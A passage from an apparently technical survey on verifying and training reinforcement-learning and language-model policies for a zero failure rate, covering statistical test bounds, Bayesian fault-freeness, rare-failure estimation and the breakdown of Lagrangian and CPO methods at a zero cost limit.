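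If the constraint is a failure rate of exactly zero and the bound is valid, the algorithm will always return "No Solution Found", even for a perfect policy. Chittepu and colleagues' version can pass at a limit of zero for two reasons, neither of which helps here. Their cost can be negative, so safe responses can offset harmful ones. They also use a bound based on Student's t-distribution, whose margin is proportional to the spread of the observed costs. If the cost were 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, a test with no failures would have no spread, so the margin would be zero and the algorithm would release the policy after two episodes. They acknowledge that this bound is exact only when the average is normally distributed, and describe an alternative, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that doesn't need this assumption. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the alternative gives an upper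 bound of 3.9% on the failure rate, about 13 times the exact binomial bound.

A Seldonian test therefore needs a positive limit, and it will also reject some good policies. If the limit is 0.1% and the algorithm requires 2,995 clean episodes, a policy with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, fails the test 26% of the time. The version with 6,294 episodes and up to two failures would reject it less than 3% of the time. But a designer who requires a safety rate of 1.0 can't use that version, because a single failure shows that the policy's safety rate is below 1.0.

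### What a Bayesian can conclude

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the results. It can assign a positive probability to a failure rate of exactly zero only if the prior already did. A uniform prior between 0 and 1 gives no weight to any single value, so the probability of exactly zero remains nil after N clean episodes. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/(N+1)), almost the same as the earlier limit.

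Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that aviation software does deserve some weight on zero. The evidence comes from reviews of its requirements, design and code. If the software has no fault with probability p₀, and otherwise fails on each flight with probability q, then it survives n flights with probability

p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ⁿ.

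As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays constant. With p₀ = 0.9, the software therefore has at least a 90% chance of never failing in flight.

How much a clean test raises the probability that the failure rate is zero depends on the alternative rate being considered. Suppose an engineer gives equal weight to a failure rate of zero and a rate of 0.001. After 2,995 episodes without a failure, the probability of zero rises from 50% to 95%. If the alternative were one in a million, it would rise only to 50.1%. The engineer rarely knows which alternative is realistic, so Rushby and colleagues use the one that gives the worst prediction. For the claim that the rate is exactly zero, the worst alternatives are arbitrarily close to zero, so no amount of clean testing is guaranteed to raise the probability noticeably above its starting value.

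Testing does help predict a limited period of use. With p₀ = 0.9 and 1,000 clean episodes, the same worst-case method gives at least a 92.7% chance that the next 10,000 episodes will also be clean. With p₀ = 0, 1,000 clean episodes give almost no assurance about the next 10,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case predictions of this kind for assessors who can state only how likely the failure rate is to fall within certain ranges. Rushby and colleagues suggest using such predictions in stages, because an aircraft type may make only 1,000 test flights before certification but 100 million or more flights in service. Regulators would first need confidence in about six months of operation by a small fleet. A clean record over those months would then support confidence in the next six months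 with a larger fleet.

The weak point is p₀. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that when a test contains no failures, the conclusions depend heavily on the prior. Engineers can't review a large neural network in the way that supports p₀ for aviation software. For an ordinary softmax policy with a dangerous action available, p₀ should be zero. A mask could justify a higher value if engineers have checked how it works.

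### What invalidates the bound

The calculation assumes that the engineers chose the policy before the test, and that the test episodes were independent and came from the same conditions as deployment. Finetuning makes each of these assumptions hard to satisfy.

Every update to the network creates a new policy, which visits different states, so a clean record for the base policy doesn't carry over. Cloete and colleagues show how to carry over part of it by limiting how much finetuning can raise the probability of any action. Training usually saves many versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and developers who test them all and keep the cleanest may choose one that passed by luck. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each is tested on its own 299 episodes. Each has about a 5% chance of completing its test without a failure, so the chance that at least one does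 is about 99%.

One correction, called the union bound or Bonferroni correction, is to divide β by the number of checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints, each then needs 757 clean episodes instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1%. The correction holds even if all the checkpoints are tested on the same scenes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a study of AI agents that reuse their benchmarks, uses it to combine two confidence bounds. Choosing one checkpoint by any method and then running 299 new episodes on it alone often takes fewer episodes. If that checkpoint fails and the developers try another, they could allow an error of β/2 for the first attempt, β/4 for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds β. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the first attempt would then need 3,688 clean episodes, and each further attempt about 690 more than the one before.

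Training on the test scenes causes a similar problem, because the policy may learn to handle only those scenes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, train a safety classifier partly on its own test data. They compensate by checking how the classifier's verdict could change if its output moved by up to a set distance, and then using the less favorable count. This correction is valid only if that distance is large enough, similar inputs produce similar outputs, and the test data resemble the real inputs. Testing on new random scenes avoids the problem, which is easy in a simulator but takes time on a real robot.

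Episodes can also be less independent than they look. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for each one, and reset the simulator so that nothing carries over. Otherwise, 3,000 episodes might consist of 30 table layouts repeated 100 times each. If the layout decides the outcome, there are only 30 independent tests, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. For milder dependence, Kaur divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 2,995 tests count as about 880 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for a proper bound.

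Evaluators also have to define what counts as one test. If a robot takes 1,000 steps in an episode, those steps aren't 1,000 independent tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) assumes that successive decisions of a car's safety monitor are independent, but calls this "only approximate, at best". Kaur describes a similar ambiguity in the published safety results for Anthropic's Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts produced a response judged too harmful, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the developers sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which matters more to users, is unknown.

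When test results depend strongly on one another, passing more tests can lower confidence in a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers an assessor who allows that failures may come in runs. As the record of tests without failure grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence in a low failure rate rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because a system that stays in a good state for a long time, and then in a bad one for just as long, would also be expected to produce a very long record without failure.

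The same caution applies to backup systems. If tests show that a policy and its emergency stop each fail in at most one case in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. This is valid only if they fail independently, and they may not, because whatever disrupts the policy's camera may also disrupt the emergency stop. *R-BED* (2026) shows that, without assuming independence, both fail together no more often than the more reliable of the two fails alone, which here is still a bound of one in 1,000.

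Deployment conditions may differ from test conditions. Suppose crowded tables make up 1% of test scenes and 20% of real ones. A policy that fails in 10% of crowded scenes and nowhere else would fail in 0.1% of test scenes but 2% of real ones. If no type of scene is more than W times as common in deployment as in the test, multiplying the test's upper bound on the failure rate by W gives a bound that holds in deployment. If some real scenes never appear in the test, W is infinite and the test gives no bound. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble ordinary users' requests. GS and colleagues repeat the test at many levels of sensor and motor noise, and approve a policy only for the levels at which it passes.

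A change in how common each scene is could raise even a very small positive failure rate, but a true rate of exactly zero would stay at zero, because zero times any factor W is zero. Only scenes or disturbances that were previously impossible could raise it.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Ordinary testing is wasteful when failures are rare, because almost every episode succeeds. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such testing can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

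Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate for that change. Suppose a dangerous scene has a probability of 0.0001 in normal use, and engineers raise it to 0.1 in the test. Each failure in that scene counts as one thousandth of a failure. In general, an outcome with probability P in normal use and Q in the test has a weight of P/Q. Averaging the weighted failures over all tests gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in normal use, provided that Q is positive for every failure that can occur in normal use. Angell and colleagues made failures more common by altering the model's internal activations, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

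Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on variations of school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Failures were concentrated in a few inputs. In one problem, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Focusing on such inputs let them use up to 156 times fewer runs. They left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure, which are the ones most like a policy with a safety rate near 1.0.

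For robots, the weights can become very large. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) choose risky terrain and forces at each step, so an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps. If each ratio is 2, a 20-step episode has a weight of about a million, and one such failure can dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by mixing ordinary samples with the risky ones. If a tenth of the samples are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10. This limit lets the method produce a high-confidence bound as well as an estimate.

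Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) combined importance sampling with extrapolation in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, they finetuned the language model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret passwords in constant time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand attempts typically contained no failure. To produce failures, they reversed the change that finetuning had made to the probability of each next word, and continued in that direction past the original model. They tried several strengths of this reversal without checking any answers, and used the results to choose a strength at which the logarithm of the failure rate seemed to rise in a straight line. At that strength, they checked 1,024 answers and found 124 failures. They calculated the line's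 slope from the word probabilities in those failures, then followed the line back to estimate the finetuned model's failure rate.

Of 41 such estimates compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to a few in 100,000, for which direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Its largest error was on a task with a failure rate of 8 in 100,000, where the estimate was about eight times too low. On another task, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, because the amplified model never produced the faulty programs that the finetuned model sometimes wrote. An engineer cannot tell from such a sample that a type of failure is missing.

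The method needs the word probabilities of both models, and a failure that becomes more common when the finetuning is reversed. With finetuning on a task reward, reversing it may well make failures less common. Every comparison had at least five failures in the direct count, so the study doesn't show how the method performs when the true rate is zero. The formula can never return zero because it multiplies a positive rate by an exponential.

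In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer. They fit a line to the ten highest scores on a transformed scale, then extend it to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce one. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. About a third of all their misuse forecasts underestimated the risk. The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and that the extreme scores follow a particular statistical pattern.

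Adversarial search looks for failures directly, for example by trying the table layouts that seem most likely to cause a spill. Finding a failure proves that the safety rate is below 1.0, though it doesn't show how common the failure is. Kaur explains how to interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose the search method finds a failure 90% of the time when one exists, and never reports a false one. An unsuccessful search then divides the odds that a failure exists by ten, no matter how rarely that failure would occur in normal use. This is much stronger evidence that the safety rate is exactly 1.0 than a few thousand ordinary episodes can give. But the 90% has to come from trials on policies with known failures, and the failures left in a well-trained policy may be much harder to find. A hundred attempts that build on one another count as only one search, because they aren't independent.

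### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof that a policy always stays inside the safe set Ω* covers every episode that the model of the world allows, including those no test would reach. It therefore shows that the failure probability in the model is exactly zero, which no amount of testing can do.

Proving that a policy is always safe requires knowing the rules of the environment and having access to the policy's internals. Cloete and colleagues avoid control theory methods because these generally need a model of the environment, and GS and colleagues consider it computationally intractable to prove the absence of errors in a neural policy that they can only query from outside. Any model used in the proof must include the possible starting states, the largest disturbances, the sensor errors, and the delay before each command takes effect. If the proof assumes that brakes always slow the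 car by at least 6 metres per second each second, it doesn't cover a car whose worn brakes slow it less than that.

These assumptions often come from data. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes a method that calculates a robot's chance of failure from the probabilities of moving between states. Engineers have to estimate those probabilities from experience, which may contain no catastrophic failures, so the method again uses worst-case Bayesian estimates. Almost-sure safety depends only on which events are possible, but a finite number of tests can't show that an event is impossible. If braking exceeds 6 metres per second squared in all 2,995 tests, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that weaker braking happens less than once in 1,000 times, but not that it never happens.

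A proof can be combined with testing. If a policy never fails while the model's assumptions hold, its real failure probability is at most the probability that an episode breaks one of them. Engineers can bound that probability by recording braking rates, sensor errors and delays. If 2,995 episodes pass without a violation, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Testing the policy directly for 2,995 episodes without a failure would give the same bound. However, the recordings describe the car and the road, so much of the data stays valid after finetuning, as long as the new policy doesn't drive in conditions that the old one avoided. Each new policy needs a new proof, but engineers don't have to repeat all the tests.

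## Why does the penalty method break down when the cost limit is zero?

Most constrained training algorithms turn the cost limit into a penalty on the reward and adjust the size of the penalty during training. The penalty rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Because the cost can't be below zero, the penalty can never fall when the limit is zero.

### Two alternating updates

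Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_c(π) its expected total cost. The Lagrangian combines them into one number:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets how much extra reward the policy must earn to justify one more unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Change the policy to increase L, keeping λ fixed.
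2. Replace λ with max{0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)}, where η is a step size.

The first step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, so standard algorithms can handle it (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022, *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*). The second step adjusts the penalty, so the designer doesn't have to choose it by hand. *Position* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Every fixed penalty the researchers tried either missed the target or overshot it and lost accuracy, while the adaptive multiplier hit the target for a wide range of step sizes. In the language-model experiments of *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), λ rose while the model's average cost was above the limit, then fell once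 the cost was below it.

In the two-route example, the short route (95% success, 1% danger) is worth 0.95 − 0.01λ and the long route (80% success, no danger) is worth 0.80. With a limit of 0.005, λ moves up and down around 15, where the two are equal, and the policy switches between the routes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that an algorithm can converge to the right average this way and still violate the constraint heavily during training, because very safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones.

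### A multiplier that only rises

With d = 0, the second step adds ηJ_c(π) to λ, and J_c(π) is never negative. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the gradient with respect to λ is then never negative either. Wagner and colleagues conclude that performance becomes highly sensitive to the starting value. After k updates,

λₖ = λ₀ + η(J_c(π₀) + J_c(π₁) + … + J_c(πₖ₋₁)).

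The multiplier therefore equals its starting value plus the step size times the total cost so far. Nothing makes this sum match the penalty that the task requires.

If λ starts at zero, η is 1, and the policy always takes the short route, λ grows by 0.01 per update and reaches 15 after 1,500 updates. If the short route fails dangerously only once in a million trips, which is 10,000 times less often, λ has to be 10,000 times larger and grows 10,000 times more slowly. It then has to reach 150,000 in steps of a millionth, which takes 150 billion updates.

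A multiplier that is too high causes a different problem. Suppose a half-trained policy takes the long route, delivers the container 40% of the time and still has an accident in 2% of trips. If earlier accidents have already raised λ to 30, the policy is worth 0.40 − 0.02 × 30 = −0.20. Standing still scores zero, so training pushes the robot towards that. A robot that stands still has no accidents, so with a limit of 0.005, λ would fall by 0.005 per update. After 2,000 updates it would reach 20, and below that value attempting a delivery scores higher than standing still. With a limit of zero, λ stays at 30, and the robot may never practise enough to become both safe and useful.

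Large multipliers also make training noisy. Suppose λ is slightly above 150,000, as the rarer danger requires, and each update uses 1,000 trips on the short route. In 99.9% of these batches there are no accidents, so the short route looks better. In nearly all the others, one accident lowers the batch's average score by about 150, although the reward for a trip is at most 1. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) describes Lagrangian training with a threshold of zero as sound in theory but unstable and poor in practice.

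### When a finite penalty is enough

When Slater's condition holds, so that some policy is strictly below the limit, λ doesn't need to be very large. Ying and colleagues prove that if a policy π̃ is below the limit by a margin ξ, the optimal multiplier satisfies

λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̃)) / ξ,

where π* is the best policy within the limit. The reason is short. At λ*, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than π*, whose Lagrangian equals J_r(π*). The Lagrangian of π̃ is at least J_r(π̃) + λ*ξ, and rearranging gives the bound.

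In the two-route example with a limit of 0.005, the long route has a margin of 0.005 and the best mixture succeeds 87.5% of the time. The bound is the reward gap divided by the margin, or 0.075/0.005 = 15. With a limit of 0.0001 it is still 15, because the gap and the margin shrink together. At a limit of exactly zero it becomes 0/0, which is undefined. General-purpose bounds grow without limit as the margin shrinks, because they replace the actual reward gap with the largest possible one. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) has a bound of about 2/(ξ(1 − γ)), where ξ is the margin. This is 40,000 when ξ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99.

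The multiplier can still be finite without the bound. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. Linear programs that have an optimal solution have finite multipliers, whether or not Slater's condition holds.

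A direct argument shows how large λ must be. For any fixed λ, the penalised problem is an ordinary one with reward r − λc, so some policy without randomness is optimal. There are finitely many such policies, and each unsafe one has a positive expected cost. The best safe policy beats all of them if λ is larger than every ratio

(J_r(π) − best safe reward) / J_c(π).

There are finitely many ratios, so the largest is finite. It is 15 for the original short route and 150,000 for the improved one. If training solves the penalised problem exactly, any λ above the largest ratio gives a policy with a safety rate of exactly 1.0.

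Dividing the penalised objective by λ gives an equivalent problem, in which training minimises cost and the reward is a secondary term of weight 1/λ. Mathematicians call this exact regularisation if a small enough secondary term leaves the solution optimal for the main goal. *Column Partition based Distributed Algorithms for Coupled Convex Sparse Optimization* (2020) reviews a general result for convex problems. Applied here, it implies that a finite λ suffices exactly when the problem of finding the best reward among minimum-cost policies has a Lagrange multiplier. Linear programs always meet this condition, but *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (2025) points out that nobody can determine the threshold without first solving the original problem. An engineer would therefore already need to know the best safe policy to set λ high enough in advance.

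With continuous actions, there may be no finite threshold. Suppose a robot can exceed its safe speed by an amount x, which adds x to the reward and causes an accident with probability x². The penalised objective x − λx² is highest at x = 1/(2λ), where the accident probability is 1/(4λ²). With λ = 1,000, that is one in four million, and no finite λ brings it to zero. The accident probability barely rises near x = 0, so a small increase in speed earns reward with almost no risk. *Variational properties of value functions* (2012) gives other convex examples in which the solution lies on the boundary of the allowed region and no classical multiplier exists.

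### Why a KL penalty always leaves some risk

Language-model finetuning usually includes a second penalty, which keeps the new policy π close to the base policy π₀. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where y runs over all possible responses to a prompt. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out the constrained version of the problem, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence while the average safety score stays above a threshold. *BSO* (2026) describes how an earlier method, Safe RLHF, handles such a constraint with a separate cost model and an adaptive multiplier.

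For a fixed λ, this problem has an exact solution. The policy should maximise

Σ_y π(y)(r(y) − λc(y)) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Define a candidate policy

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z_λ,

where Z_λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) − λc(y) = β ln(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z_λ. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z_λ − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

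The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π_λ. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this solution to train on preference data relabelled according to r − λc.

This formula is a softmax, so for any λ it gives a positive probability to every unsafe response the base policy can produce. Suppose 10% of the base policy's responses are unsafe, each with a cost of 1, all responses earn the same reward, and β is 0.1.

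| Multiplier λ | Probability of an unsafe response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | about 1 in 4.4 billion |

A modest penalty therefore makes unsafe responses extremely rare. But an adaptive multiplier is slow to reach that size, because each update adds only η times the remaining unsafe probability. If training solves for π_λ exactly after every update, the unsafe probability falls to roughly β/(ηt) after t updates. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about one in 10,000 after 1,000 updates and one in ten million after a million.

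The exact solution to the zero-cost problem gives unsafe responses a probability of zero and safe ones a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). If all rewards are equal and the original policy responds safely with probability 0.9, the solution divides each safe response's original probability by 0.9. The logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities is then −ln 0.9 for every response the new policy can give, so the KL divergence is also −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). With β = 0.1, the KL penalty lowers the objective by only about 0.01.

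If rewards differ, the loss is −β ln(1 − u), where u is the probability of an unsafe response under the best unconstrained policy. If finetuning for reward alone would make 60% of responses unsafe, the loss is about 0.09. As u approaches zero, so does the loss. In the two-route example, by contrast, the robot loses 0.15 however rare the danger is. A language model can avoid the unsafe responses and keep all the others, but the robot must give up a whole route. For the robot, u would be the probability of choosing the short route, which may be close to 1.

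The penalty can't reach this low-KL solution because of how KL divergence behaves near zero probability. Starting from the safe-only policy, allowing unsafe responses with a tiny probability p reduces the KL term by roughly βp ln(1/p) and adds a penalty of λp. However large λ is, the reduction exceeds the added penalty once p is small enough. The direction of the divergence also matters. The reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is infinite for any policy that excludes a response the base policy can give, so using it instead would rule out the exact solution.

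Developers can still produce the exact solution without a penalty. If they draw responses from the best unconstrained policy and redraw until one is safe, the results follow the safe-only distribution. With 10% of responses unsafe, this takes 1.11 draws on average. However, the safety check has to recognise every unsafe response.

### What "zero constraint violation" means in the theory

Several theoretical papers prove that Lagrangian methods can achieve "zero constraint violation". *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows a small violation, from strict feasibility, which allows none. In both cases, a violation means an expected total is on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022), the total is a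 sum of scores between −1 and 1, and its expected value must be at least zero, so good steps can offset bad ones.

These proofs usually tighten the constraint to allow for the error that training from samples leaves in the policy's expected cost. If that error is at most κ, training with a limit of d − κ keeps the expected cost at or below d. In the two-route example, with a limit of 0.005 and κ = 0.001, the tightened limit would be 0.004, and the robot's success rate would be 86% instead of 87.5%.

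Slater's condition ensures that a policy can meet the stricter target without losing much reward. If some policy has a margin of ξ, mixing it into the optimal policy with weight κ/ξ is enough to meet the tighter limit. The reward lost is then at most κ/ξ times the difference between the two policies' rewards. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015, which matches the drop from 87.5% to 86%. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, also obtain a loss on the order of κ divided by the margin.

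Tightening the limit by κ makes the multiplier problem worse when costs are non-negative and the limit is zero, because the target becomes −κ, which no policy can reach. Even if the policy never fails, its cost is κ above the target, so the multiplier λ grows by ηκ at every update, where η is the step size. The explicit recipe in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) fails in another way. It tightens the constraint by εζ/32 and caps λ at 8/ζ, where ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ζ is the largest margin any policy has. If ζ is zero, the tightening disappears and the cap becomes infinite. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* rules out a limit of zero by assuming that some policy has a cost that is non-negative and strictly below the threshold.

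The amount of data needed also increases as the margin shrinks. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that, for S states and A actions, strict feasibility requires on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

samples, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The margin can't exceed the limit when costs are non-negative, so reducing the limit from 0.1 to 0.001 can multiply this number by 10,000. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds a similar gap for a learner that has to explore. With episodes of H steps, it needs about SAH³/ε² samples if small violations are acceptable, which is no more than an unconstrained learner needs. If no violation is acceptable, the paper's bound is SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), larger by a factor of (H/ζ)². For 100-step episodes and a margin of 1, that factor is 10,000.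 The relaxed bound doesn't contain ζ, so a vanishing margin doesn't make it infinite, but it only promises a small expected cost.

Chen and colleagues show that Slater's condition is necessary for learning offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. When the condition fails, every algorithm has some problem on which its expected violation after N samples is at least of order 1/√N. A hundred times as much data reduces this lower bound by a factor of ten, and no finite amount reduces it to zero. But their scores range from −1 to 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't settle what happens when costs are never negative.

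A simpler argument covers that case, though it gives a smaller minimum failure probability. Suppose the data contain N trials of each of two actions. In one world, the first action fails with probability 1/N and the second never fails. In the other, the roles are reversed. In either world, the data contain no failures about 37% of the time, and then they don't distinguish the two actions. Whatever rule the algorithm follows, its policy fails with an average probability of at least about 0.18/N in at least one of the two worlds. With 1,000 trials of each action, that is about one in 5,400, even though each world has a perfectly safe policy. A penalty can't remove this risk because it adds no information about which action is safe.

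### Better ways to adjust the multiplier

In control engineering, the standard update for λ is called integral control because it responds to the accumulated error. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to the error's rate of change. These two terms dampen the swings that occur when λ overshoots.

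With a limit of zero, the proportional term is still useful because it raises λ as soon as an accident occurs and falls again when the cost does. But the accumulated term never falls, so λ can't drop below it. Damping also matters less, since the policy can't overshoot to a cost below zero. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the ordinary Lagrangian method, even with heavy tuning. On a car navigation task, PID had a lower mean cost during training, 13.7 against 16.7, but a higher 99th percentile, 83 against 64.

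*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate controller that includes the classical and PID updates as special cases. It reports up to 74% fewer safety violations. Even a 74% reduction leaves about a quarter of the violations, which doesn't meet a required safety rate of 1.0.

Another remedy is to lower the multiplier deliberately. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), which trains neural networks with a limited number of active connections, resets λ to zero whenever the network meets its constraint. Without resets, the accumulated penalty removed more connections than necessary. Resetting λ would be risky for a robot with a limit of zero. A policy that fails in 1% of trips completes a batch of 100 without an accident 37% of the time, and each such batch would cancel the penalty. Even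 if the policy were safe, a reset would make the short route attractive again.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a temporary correction. Their effective multiplier is

λ + αw·max{g, 0}, with w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + ε).

Here g is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, ∇g is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, α is the fraction of the excess to remove, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correction is stronger where the cost changes little when the policy changes. It disappears when the cost reaches zero, so it leaves no permanent increase.

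This design also counteracts a softmax policy's slow removal of dangerous actions, because w grows like 1/p² as the probability p of a dangerous action shrinks. With two actions, the correction therefore reduces p by a roughly constant factor at each update, until p² becomes comparable to ε. The correction also requires a sampled failure, and if p is 0.0001 per episode, 99% of batches of 100 episodes contain none. The ordinary part of the multiplier still only rises, and the method's theory assumes Slater's condition.

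Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different observation. For a fixed policy, the exact best response of the multiplier is zero if the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value if it is above. They replace this jump with a smooth response. Between its lower and upper ends, the response at a limit of zero is

λ = k(c + m),

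where c is the average cost, m is an average that gives more weight to episodes with high penalised returns, and k sets the strength of the response.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with limits of 5, 25 and 50. On a simulated four-legged robot with a limit of 25, it reduced the share of training updates above the limit from 38.7% to 6.7%. With a limit of zero, the multiplier λ would fall to zero as the cost did. In the two-route example, with their default k of 0.1, λ would stay below 0.002, but the robot needs a λ of 15 to choose the long route. Increasing k helps but can't produce a policy that never fails, because such a policy would have λ = 0, and with no penalty the robot would return to the short route. The method therefore can't settle on a safe policy in any problem where acting safely reduces reward.

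When the cost limit is zero, raising the multiplier on a planned schedule may be more sensible than making it depend on accidents. Wagner and colleagues describe an existing method, P3O, whose multiplier rises linearly to a fixed maximum. The designer can keep the penalty low while the robot learns the task and then raise it, but still has to guess a high enough maximum.

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids the multiplier by introducing a budget z for the task cost, such as time or energy. For each budget, training minimises the larger of two numbers, the worst safety violation and the amount by which the task cost exceeds z. A separate search then finds the smallest budget for which neither number is positive. Because the objective subtracts z instead of multiplying by it, a large z doesn't inflate the gradients. *Solving Multi-Agent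 Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* extends the method to groups of robots. Training still has to estimate the worst violation from sampled episodes, so it can miss a one-in-a-million accident, as a penalty method can.

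## How do training algorithms perform with a cost limit of zero?

Some algorithms enforce a cost limit without a multiplier that builds up over training. When the limit is zero, they tend to learn policies that are fairly safe but hardly do the task. A newer method recovers some of the task performance, but its policies still fail in about a third of episodes on the hardest simulated navigation tasks.

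### Constrained Policy Optimization and its recovery step

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the best known of these algorithms, CPO. At each update, CPO looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J̃_r(π) subject to J̃_c(π) ≤ d and KL(π ‖ πₖ) ≤ δ,

where πₖ is the current policy, and J̃_r and J̃_c are estimates of the reward and cost. The estimates come from episodes of the current policy, so they are accurate only for policies that behave much like it. The limit δ on the average KL divergence keeps the search among such policies, which together form the trust region. CPO works out the multiplier afresh at each update, so earlier accidents leave no lasting penalty.

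The estimates can still be wrong, and then an update can break the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how much the new policy's actions change the expected future cost, in the state where that change is largest. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, the bound permits a cost of 1.4 above the limit. That matters little when the limit is 25, but when the limit is zero it permits failures.

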